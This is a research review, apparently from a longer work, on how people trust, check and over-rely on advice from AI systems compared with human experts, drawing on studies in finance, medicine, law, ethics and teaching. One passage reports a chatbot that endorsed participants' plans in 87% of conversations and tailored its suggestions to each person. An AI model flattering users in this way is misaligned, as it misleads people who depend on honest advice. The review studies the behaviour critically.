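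Gallup found that 79% of Americans say they have confidence in financial advisers and fewer than 30% say they trust AI for financial guidance, according to Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*. In an HSBC survey of about 10,000 wealthy investors in ten markets, 73% used AI in finance and investment, but only 12% called it the most influential factor in their last investment decision. Both results suit the firms behind the surveys, since HSBC sells investment advice and Gallup worked with Edward Jones, a financial advisory firm. The 12% figure is also reliable only if investors know what influenced them, which the Olympic experiment gives reason to doubt.

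### Preferring one adviser and following both

Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, compared people's stated preferences for human or AI advice with their decisions in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants, reported in November 2026. Most participants preferred human advice, but human and AI advice influenced their decisions about equally. Musso and Kappes (2023) had earlier presented two similar experiments. Participants said which adviser they preferred and played an investment game with money at stake, receiving either human or AI advice over 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other. The researchers measured how much participants took the advice into account.

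The stated preference could still matter a good deal outside the laboratory, where people choose their advisers. If 70% of investors consult a person and 30% consult an AI, human advisers will have more than twice as much influence overall, even if investors follow both kinds of adviser equally closely.

Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found a similar pattern with everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as well.

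In another experiment, people held the opposite opinion, and their behaviour again didn't differ. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it in a chat with another participant, and some had no discussion.

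Participants rated the chatbot 0.98 standard deviations above the human advisers for rationality and 0.92 above them for trustworthiness. With gaps that large, the chatbot's average rating would exceed about four in five of the human advisers' ratings. Yet participants donated £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because the averages and test statistics imply that donations after the chatbot could be anywhere from about £8 lower to £3 higher than after a human adviser.

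Trust may have influenced behaviour without producing a difference in donations, because the two kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same thing. When they named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so someone who trusted the chatbot more had no reason to donate a different amount. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so its suggestions in the chats seem to have depended on the person it was talking to. A better test of trust would use advisers who recommend clearly different amounts.

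Effort and agreement probably contributed a lot to the high ratings. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote about 65. It endorsed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and participants rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. Reliance is also hard to detect when an adviser endorses people's existing plans, because their answers don't change.

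The human advisers were other participants with no expertise in charity or ethics. Only 64% of the people they advised believed their adviser was human, but the main results were the same among those who did. So people trusted a fluent chatbot more than a stranger who typed a few lines, which is compatible with the polls in which people preferred human financial advisers.

Attitudes may better predict which individuals an adviser will mislead. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when they received guidance from an AI, but not when it came from a human. In Gaube's and Vinas's studies of physicians, however, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed bad advice, so a hospital that used an attitude questionnaire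 to find the doctors most at risk might pick the wrong ones.

### Health advice from a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT

Stated trust depends on the question asked, as in the experiment with 1,502 US adults that Dolan reported. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed each participant conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

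Participants rated the credibility of the advice on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also rated whether the patient should take the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4, with averages of 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22. The difference between the human nurse and the AI nurse was 10% of the scale's range for credibility but only about 5% for taking the advice. Even the second question was about someone else's health, so it doesn't show what participants would do themselves.

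Participants doubted surprising advice more when it concerned a possible emergency. In one scenario, a patient had chest discomfort. Some participants read the expected advice, which was to go to the emergency room. Others read that the patient should treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers had designed this surprising advice to be accurate, but participants rated it 0.48 points less credible than the expected advice. In a scenario about diet and cholesterol, the difference was only 0.20 points.

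Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. But people may also be responding sensibly to the risks. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes an evening, while staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before accepting advice to stay at home. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

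Medical sceptics, who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did, though the correlation was weak (0.18, or about 3% of the variation in ratings). They did not rate ChatGPT higher than others did. People who distrust doctors therefore don't always distrust advice in general, and a few who would dispute a nurse's advice might accept the same advice from a medical program.

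### Ethical advice before and after reading it

*The Ethicist* is a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 of these dilemmas in Appiah's style. They then divided 642 people into three groups and presented the dilemmas to each group in a different way.

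| What the group saw | Question | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| dilemmas only | would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| dilemmas and both answers, with sources named | which advice is more useful? | 46.8% |
| dilemmas and both answers, with sources hidden | which advice is more useful? | 53.7% |

The 27.4% and 46.8% figures come from different people answering different questions, so the rise does not establish that people dropped a prejudice against AI once they saw how good its advice was. Someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still want to take a painful family problem to a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording may explain part of the rise.

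The comparison between the second and third groups doesn't have this problem. Hiding the sources raised the AI's share by 6.9 percentage points. Labels had a similar effect in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, where they changed laypeople's use of advice by six points. Even with the sources named, participants chose the AI's advice almost half of the time.

None of the three figures measures uncritical acceptance. Participants in the second and third groups read two competing answers side by side, which is more scrutiny than most advice gets. The 27.4% is evidence of how many people would take a moral problem to an AI in the first place, which a court or hospital would want to know before building a system to offer AI advice.

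### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed with the AI

Jurors' opinions about whether someone behaved acceptably have direct consequences because they become verdicts. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge, as jurors would, a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the participants answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

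In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% did after the same kind of disagreement.

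In the brain-bleed case, disagreeing with a correct AI lowered support for the radiologist by about 17 percentage points, while making the same mistake as the AI raised it by about six. If the researchers spread participants evenly over the ten versions of the story, each group had about 133 people, so the six-point difference could easily be chance, but the 17-point difference is much too large to be.

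The jurors may have been fair, because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm ignores evidence that the radiologist in the version without AI never received. But the jurors knew the alarm was correct, and the radiologist could not have known that at the time. Some participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, and giving jurors error rates made them less likely to rule against the radiologist. No version had a second radiologist raise the alarm, so the study doesn't show whether jurors would have been more forgiving of a doctor who overruled a human colleague.

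Every radiologist in the study had missed a real disease. The results therefore suggest that radiologists face much more legal pressure to accept an AI's alarms than its reassurance, since half of the jurors still blamed a radiologist whose AI had also missed the bleed. A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false can protect themselves by ordering another scan. Bernstein is concerned that this will lead to "defensive medicine", in which patients have expensive and worrying tests they don't need.

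Treatment decisions may involve similar pressure. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The legal scholars who ran it concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people assume.

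In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI or the hospitals that adopt it. Such a law would be fairer to doctors who had no way of spotting the AI's mistake. But if it protected doctors who followed the AI when it was wrong and not those who overruled it when it was right, doctors would have even less reason to check its advice.

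A second mock-jury experiment suggests that jurors care how the doctor came to disagree with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed despite an AI's alarm. 75% held the radiologist responsible when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alarm, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for the extra reading. But many radiologists don't have time to read every scan twice.

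### Colleagues and the doctor who relied on AI

Colleagues can make a doctor less willing to use AI. In an experiment reported in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to judge a physician who prescribed a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The prescription was the same in every version, but the physician used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify the decision.

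On a scale from 1 to 7, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 without AI, 3.79 with AI as the main tool and 4.99 with AI as a check. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern. Yet the clinicians rated the technology as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7). They apparently thought that AI could help with a decision but that a good doctor shouldn't need it.

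Part of the drop may reflect a reasonable objection to uncritical acceptance, because a physician who uses AI as the main tool may not have thought the case through. That can't explain the lower rating for the physician who only verified a decision with AI. Asking anyone for help may look like weakness, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which people who seek advice appear less competent. But their experiment had no version in which the physician asked a human specialist, so it can't show whether the penalty is specific to AI. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list completed the survey, so those with strong views on AI may be over-represented.

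Fear of looking incompetent discourages doctors from using AI, and fear of a lawsuit encourages them to accept its findings, but these pressures usually arise at different moments. A doctor decides whether to open a chatbot, and can avoid colleagues' disapproval by not using it or not mentioning it. A radiologist whose hospital runs an AI on every scan has no such choice. Once an alarm is on record, overruling it creates a legal risk, so accepting it is safer for the radiologist even when the alarm is probably false. The same doctor might therefore ignore a useful chatbot and accept a doubtful alarm. Neither experiment observed doctors making decisions, so how often this happens is unknown. Both jurors and colleagues thought better of a doctor who had formed a view before turning to the AI.

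## Studies of the mental process: why people do not check

A doctor who doesn't open the X-ray may have a good reason, since checking takes time and can introduce errors. Psychologists have also looked for causes that might stop people from checking even when it is worth the effort. Some of these causes apply more to human advisers and others more to machines, so they could explain why people examine one kind of advice less than the other. Their experiments, like most research on advice, rarely recorded whether participants looked at the evidence.

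### The illusion of understanding a human expert

In 2013 a US court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years, partly because a risk formula rated him likely to reoffend. Loomis argued on appeal that the formula was secret, so nobody could find out how it had produced the rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that judges don't usually explain how they assess a defendant's risk either, and that people seem less concerned about this. They suspected that people mistakenly believe they understand how a human expert decides.

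Three online experiments tested this, each with about 400 participants. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a particular decision. Half of them first had to explain the process in detail and mark any gaps in their explanation.

| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
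|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge assesses risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| recruiter assesses a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| radiologist reads an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

When people had to explain the process, the gap between judge and algorithm fell from 1.39 points to 0.19. The gap between recruiter and algorithm fell less, from 1.77 to 0.80, perhaps because people really do know more about how a person judges an interview. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion about medical decisions in preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants.

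Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that an expert does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and told others the opposite. The first group rated their understanding of a judge's method higher (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups gave almost the same ratings for an algorithm. In another experiment, thinking about how they differed from a radiologist lowered participants' sense of understanding the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25.

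The illusion is a reason to expect people to check human experts less than AI systems. A judge who thinks they understand how a psychologist reached a conclusion has little reason to read the test scores. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports some indirect support. Participants agreed more strongly that an algorithm should have to explain a risk assessment than that a judge should (5.79 against 5.17). In another experiment, participants imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had turned them down for a job. They trusted the recruiter's decision more (4.05 against 2.88), and felt understanding statistically accounted for 0.44 of the 1.17-point difference.

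Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, a digest for the British Psychological Society, offers another reason why people trust experts without an explanation. Becoming a judge takes years and is highly competitive, so people may take a judge's career as evidence of good judgement. This could explain the trust, but not why people feel they understand the decision process much less once they try to explain it.

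The illusion's effect on actual checking is also unclear. Someone who finds a program incomprehensible might demand an explanation, or might accept its output because checking seems hopeless. Bonezzi and colleagues add that people who imagine themselves in the expert's place can trust the expert less. For example, a person who would favour applicants from their own background may suspect a recruiter of doing the same. Their participants were laypeople with no information about how the decision-makers worked, whereas many judges have read hundreds of psychological reports.

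### Steadier opinions of people

An adviser's mistakes give people a reason to check more carefully only if the mistakes change their opinion of the adviser. Trudel, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Neural activity tracking identity and confidence in social information*, studied how 24 people updated such opinions. In one version of the task, participants saw the faces of advisers who had each predicted where a flower would appear on a circle. In the other, they judged how far fruit would fall from different trees. The sources in the two versions were equally accurate.

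Participants set an interval around each prediction and won points if the target fell inside it. Narrower intervals won more points, so the width measured their confidence in the source. They then saw how far off the prediction had been, and later received another prediction from the same source.

Participants changed their intervals less between encounters with a human adviser than between encounters with a tree. After the first encounter, an unexpected result also changed their next interval less if the source was human. They seemed to give more weight to what they had seen of the adviser earlier.

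eLife's *Reliable sources*, a summary of the study for general readers, adds that people consider non-human sources less reliable than humans. The paper itself found no significant difference in average confidence. What differed was how steady that confidence was, and steadiness wasn't a mistake here. Each source kept the same average accuracy throughout, so it made sense not to overreact to a single result, and participants' intervals matched the true errors of the human advisers more closely than those of the trees. The same habit would be harmful with a psychologist whose work had become careless.

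The study is weak evidence about AI because people don't regard a tree as an expert. Participants could reasonably expect a person's skill to last, but how fruit falls to vary with the wind. A diagnostic program is more like the person in this respect, so people might form equally steady opinions of it.

### Seeing the adviser make a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, argue that people forgive errors by humans more readily than errors by algorithms. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants saw the results of 15 of their own forecasts, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own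 forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

The model was off by about 23 percentile points on average and the participants by about 27. Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, even though the participants' errors were about twice as large as the model's.

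The confidence ratings suggest that people had expected too much of the model. On a five-point scale, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence at 3.04 in the model and 2.70 in themselves. Those who had seen only the model's results gave ratings of 2.49 and 2.60. Seeing the model's errors therefore lowered confidence in it to only slightly below participants' confidence in themselves. Even so, across the studies most people who were equally confident in both chose the human forecasts.

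In most of these studies the human forecaster was the participant, so the results concern people's confidence in themselves rather than in a human adviser. Only the last study offered a choice between the model and another person, an earlier participant. On average across the groups, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model by about 0.42 points, while seeing the person's results lowered confidence in the person by about 0.18, even though the model's errors were smaller. The person was a stranger with no special expertise, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a mistake by a senior doctor.

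In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that make mistakes because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from them. Trudel and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that people expect human advisers to perform consistently. Either belief could lead people to excuse a doctor's mistake, because they expect the doctor to do better next time or because they think the mistake was unusual.

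Later tests had mixed results. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. This result concerns overall use, so people may still punish algorithms more than humans for errors. A 2023 experiment with repeated forecasts tested the reaction to errors directly and did not confirm its prediction that people would turn away from the algorithm immediately after bad advice. In Bogert and colleagues' counting experiment, however, people discounted wrong advice slightly more when it came from the algorithm.

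This cause only applies when people find out about errors. A judge hardly ever learns that a competence opinion was wrong, whether it came from a psychologist or a program. Even seeing outcomes may not be enough, since the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw the results of 60 patients and still believed the AI's meaningless labels. Abandoning an algorithm after an error is also different from checking it, since a doctor who rejects every later diagnosis without looking at the X-ray is no more careful than one who accepts them all.

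### Leaning towards an adviser, or weighing the image differently

If people agree with a radiologist more often than with a program, they may have been inclined to agree with the radiologist before looking at the X-ray. Or the image may have seemed to support the judgment more strongly once they knew a radiologist had made it. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with a model that uses response times as well as agreements, but not by counting agreements alone.

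van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran two experiments with 46 laypeople each. Participants looked at X-rays of limbs and pressed a key to agree or disagree with advice about whether a bone was broken. A cue above each image attributed the advice to "AI" or to humans, who were "Other participants" in the first experiment and "Radiologists" in the second. The advice was right roughly 60–67% of the time.

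In the model, each decision is a race between two tallies, one for agreeing and one for disagreeing. Both grow as the person looks at the image, and the person answers when one reaches a threshold. Leaning towards an adviser in advance gives the "agree" tally a head start. Weighing the image differently changes how fast the tallies grow. A more cautious person sets a higher threshold, which slows both agreement and disagreement.

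Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to answer with AI advice than with advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than with advice from radiologists. The head start and the growth rates did not appear to depend on the adviser, so van Maanen and colleagues attribute the delay to caution. In the first experiment, when participants agreed with correct advice, the tally had to grow by 3.90 units with the AI and 3.51 with humans. It grew by 4.01 units a second, so the extra time was

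(3.90 − 3.51) / 4.01 ≈ 0.10 seconds

which is close to the observed delay.

The evidence for greater caution is weaker in the second experiment, which had the more relevant human adviser. The estimated probability that the AI's threshold was higher than the radiologists' ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on the advice and the answer. A probability of 50% would mean no evidence either way. Participants agreed less with the AI than with radiologists when the advice correctly reported no fracture (88% against 92%), but the source of the advice made no significant difference when the image showed a fracture.

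Van Maanen and colleagues call the delay "algorithm aversion", but participants took longer both to accept and to reject the AI's advice, so "a tiny amount of extra scrutiny" might be a better description. The experiments also showed participants messages telling them to respond faster, so they are weak evidence about whether a doctor with ten minutes to spare would study the image.

Van Maanen and colleagues estimate from the model that the tendency to agree with advice from either source was 5 to 30 times the size of the difference between AI and human advice. This tendency may not be a true head start, however. People can't know before looking whether the advice is right, so a head start should be equally large for right and wrong advice. With human advice in the first experiment, the estimate was 0.17 units when the advice was right and 1.85 when it was wrong. The estimate probably reflects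 something that happens after people start looking, such as seeing signs of a fracture because the cue mentioned one.

### Fitting in with colleagues

People may also accept a colleague's opinion because they don't want to stand out or cause offence. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to separate this motive from the sensible use of that opinion as evidence. They asked 60 people to imagine being an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. Each participant learned one symptom and the opinions of one to three human or AI clinicians. Each piece of information was right two-thirds of the time, so it should have doubled the odds of the diagnosis it supported.

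The researchers used confidence ratings to estimate how much weight participants gave each source. A weight of w multiplies the odds by 2 to the power w, and the correct weight is 1.

| Source | Weight | Effect on a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| the symptom | 1.41 | rises to 73% |
| a human clinician | 1.00 | rises to 67% |
| an AI clinician | 0.87 | rises to 65% |

Participants gave human opinions more weight than AI opinions. They followed the symptom more often when only human clinicians supported it (84%) than when only AI clinicians did (78%), but the difference in the last column is only about two percentage points. They gave the symptom too much weight, so they weren't deferring blindly to either group.

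Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight participants gave human opinions as social influence, because participants were told that the humans and the AI were equally accurate. But no real colleague was present to approve or disapprove. Participants may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have found human advice more informative.

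In a second study, 50 people saw advisers whose accuracy varied and was shown in a bar chart. This time they gave human and AI opinions equal weight, about 0.30 each. The result could mean that displaying accuracy removes the preference for humans. Participants may also have found the task confusing, since they chose a disease only 68% of the time even when the evidence made it 99% likely.

Conformity is probably stronger in a real hospital, where a refusal can annoy a senior colleague, as the nurses in Hofling's study knew. Staff could still feel social pressure to follow a program if a manager has told them to.

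### How people rate their own judgement

People who think they are good at a task have less reason to take advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 participants logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. After six questions they estimated their score. Those who overestimated it had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly.

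He and colleagues conclude that overrating one's own ability leads to under-reliance. The causation may also run the other way, because someone who rejects good advice scores lower and is therefore more likely to have overestimated their score. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes gave them a more accurate view of their performance. But afterwards, those who had overrated themselves switched to the advice in only 36% of disagreements, up from 31%, and the increase could be due to chance.

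Overconfidence probably makes people resist advice from humans as well as from AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who were confident in their own abilities asked others for advice less often. The study by He and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so it can't show whether overconfident people resist AI advice more than human advice.

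Advice can also change how confident people are. In the 440-person study that Salvador reports, Soleimanof and Neufeld asked participants to predict how much money another player had given them after a short conversation. The researchers set a supposed AI estimate above or below each prediction. This conflicting advice lowered participants' confidence, especially among those who rejected it.

Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of the more confident. People who don't know how good advice is should rely on it more when they are less confident, as these participants did. Among participants whose confidence was a poor guide, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice.

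A doctor who loses confidence each time they overrule a program might eventually stop overruling it, but the experiment didn't follow anyone over time. It also had no group without advice, so some of the lost confidence could have come from answering twice. There was no human adviser either, so we can't tell whether disagreeing with a respected colleague would be more unsettling.

### Reasons to trust a machine more

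In an experimental financial market described in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, human and algorithmic advisers posed an identical risk of betrayal. The paper reports that participants feared betrayal by the human expert but not by the algorithm, and that this fear made them less willing to hand decisions to the human, which reduced their later earnings by 20%. The lack of such fear towards algorithms might help explain why disclosing a bank's interest did not weaken its chatbot's influence in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

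People may also follow a machine because they think it is more competent. Goulas and colleagues proposed this explanation for the Greek teachers who left an AI's harsh mark in place, but the teachers' own ratings fit it poorly.

### Which adviser each cause favours

| Possible cause | Adviser people would question less | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| illusion of understanding | human | effect on checking is unknown |
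| steadier opinions of people | human, after mistakes | the non-human source was a tree |
| harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors | human, after mistakes | later results are mixed |
| more caution with AI advice | human, very slightly | weak evidence when the humans were radiologists |
| wish to fit in | human | the preference disappeared in a second study |
| fear of betrayal | machine | tested with financial advisers |
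| belief that AI is more competent | machine | depends on the task |
| overrating one's own skill | probably neither | no human adviser in the AI experiment |
| loss of confidence after a disagreement | unknown | no human adviser |

More of these causes favour human advisers, but they differ in strength and depend on the situation, so the count alone doesn't settle the question. The illusion of understanding could affect a judge reading a first report from an unfamiliar psychologist. The reaction to errors matters more in a hospital where doctors see a program's mistakes every week. Fear of betrayal should be stronger when one side is paying the expert than when the court appointed them.

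The causes may also partly cancel out, which would fit the small and inconsistent label effects among professionals. They may instead be real but weak compared with the tendency to agree with advice from anyone. Researchers could test whether the illusion of understanding affects checking by asking half of a group of judges to explain how a psychologist or a program assesses competence, then recording how many in each half open the test scores.

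## Trials of changes to decision support

A hospital can change what a program displays, and when, more easily than it can change how its doctors feel about the program. Researchers have tested several such changes. The danger is that a change makes people reject more advice of every kind, including advice that would have helped them.

Suppose a remedy raises the share of right decisions by g when the advice is wrong and lowers it by h when the advice is right. By the same reasoning as in the checking model, the remedy improves decisions only if the adviser's accuracy is below g/(g + h). If g is 20 points and h is 5 points, the adviser must be right less than 80% of the time for the remedy to help. Researchers often make a third to a half of the advice wrong so that they have enough errors to study. A remedy that works in such an experiment could still make decisions worse in a hospital whose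 program is right 95% of the time.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Officials who use RisCanvi, the Catalan prison program, see its rating first and then confirm or change it, so they never have to state their own view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether this order matters. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and in the last case it contradicted the witnesses.

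One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group did these steps in reverse order. The table shows the share of people who were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

| Order | Own judgement | Rating with the AI's on screen |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| own judgement first | 66.2% | 43.2% |

The large gap between 66.2% and 36.8% measures the harm the AI's error did, not the benefit of deciding first. People who decided first still saw the wrong rating afterwards, and many then abandoned a correct judgement. Their final answers were right in 43.2% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

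Of the 150 participants, 25 adopted the AI's wrong rating and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. Counting only the participants who adopted the AI's rating would have missed most of the wrong ratings.

The second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result. With the AI's rating on screen, 31.3% of those who had decided first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues conclude that deciding first is advisable but not sufficient. They suggest that the human should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements.

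A trial with trainee teachers was more encouraging. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave 240 trainees from one Chinese university 12 classroom problems and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each case. In one problem, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

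Some of the trainees recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation together with the problem. Half of the recommendations were misleading. These are the final answers:

| Final answer | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| right, when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| same plan and reason as the AI, when the AI was wrong | 25.8% | 46.8% |
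| right, when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as a third group who had no AI. Answering first raised scores by 16.2 points (g) when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 1.0 point (h) when it was right, so it should help whenever the AI is right less than 16.2/17.2 ≈ 94% of the time.

That threshold depends heavily on h, which the trial measured imprecisely. The confidence interval for the good advice runs from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of about 3. If the loss were 12 points, deciding first would help only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time. Yan did not preregister the analysis and warns that finding no significant loss doesn't establish that there is none.

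In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and some had to think about the problem before they could use the AI's suggestion. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions but also fewer of its right ones.

Deciding first protected the trainee teachers but not the participants in the criminal cases, and the screens may partly explain the difference. Agudo's participants finished by confirming or modifying the AI's rating, which made that rating the starting point again, whereas the trainees finished by giving their own answer. The trainees had also committed to a reason, which gave them something specific to compare with the AI's argument. Neither experiment varied these features, so this explanation is a guess.

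The trainees' results also support the suspicion that judge-advisor experiments, which always ask for an answer first, understate over-reliance in ordinary work.

### Warnings about errors

A warning takes almost no effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

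In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the ten critical samples. Those who read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who read neither misclassified 29%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that the wording matters. The "20% wrong" group did clearly better only than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

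The other two experiments used the same general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. Its effects were quite different in the two samples of online participants.

| Errors on the critical samples, with the AI on | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | about 17% | about 30% | no such group |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the third experiment, nearly all the errors on these samples came from the AI, and the warning prevented hardly any of them. The warning may have helped later, though. After the AI was switched off, the warned group made errors on 15% of the critical samples, the unwarned group on 24% and the group that never had an AI on 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from taking on the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group was significantly worse than the group without AI. But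 the comparison that matters is between the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. They still followed the AI on the samples where it was wrong, so ignorance of its error rate doesn't seem to be the problem. A general warning didn't identify which recommendations they needed to check.

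The warnings did no visible harm, since people made about as few mistakes on the other samples with them as without them. However, most of those samples were easy to classify without help, so participants could ignore the AI and do just as well. A doctor who needs the program's help could do much worse by ignoring it.

### Marking the doubtful cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, have since tested a more specific remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they gave 72 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. All the physicians had training in using such models, at least ten hours of it according to the trial's registry entry. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

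The physicians in one group also saw two cues, which the researchers call nudges. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was an accuracy rating for the recommendation they were viewing, shown with a traffic-light colour. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families.

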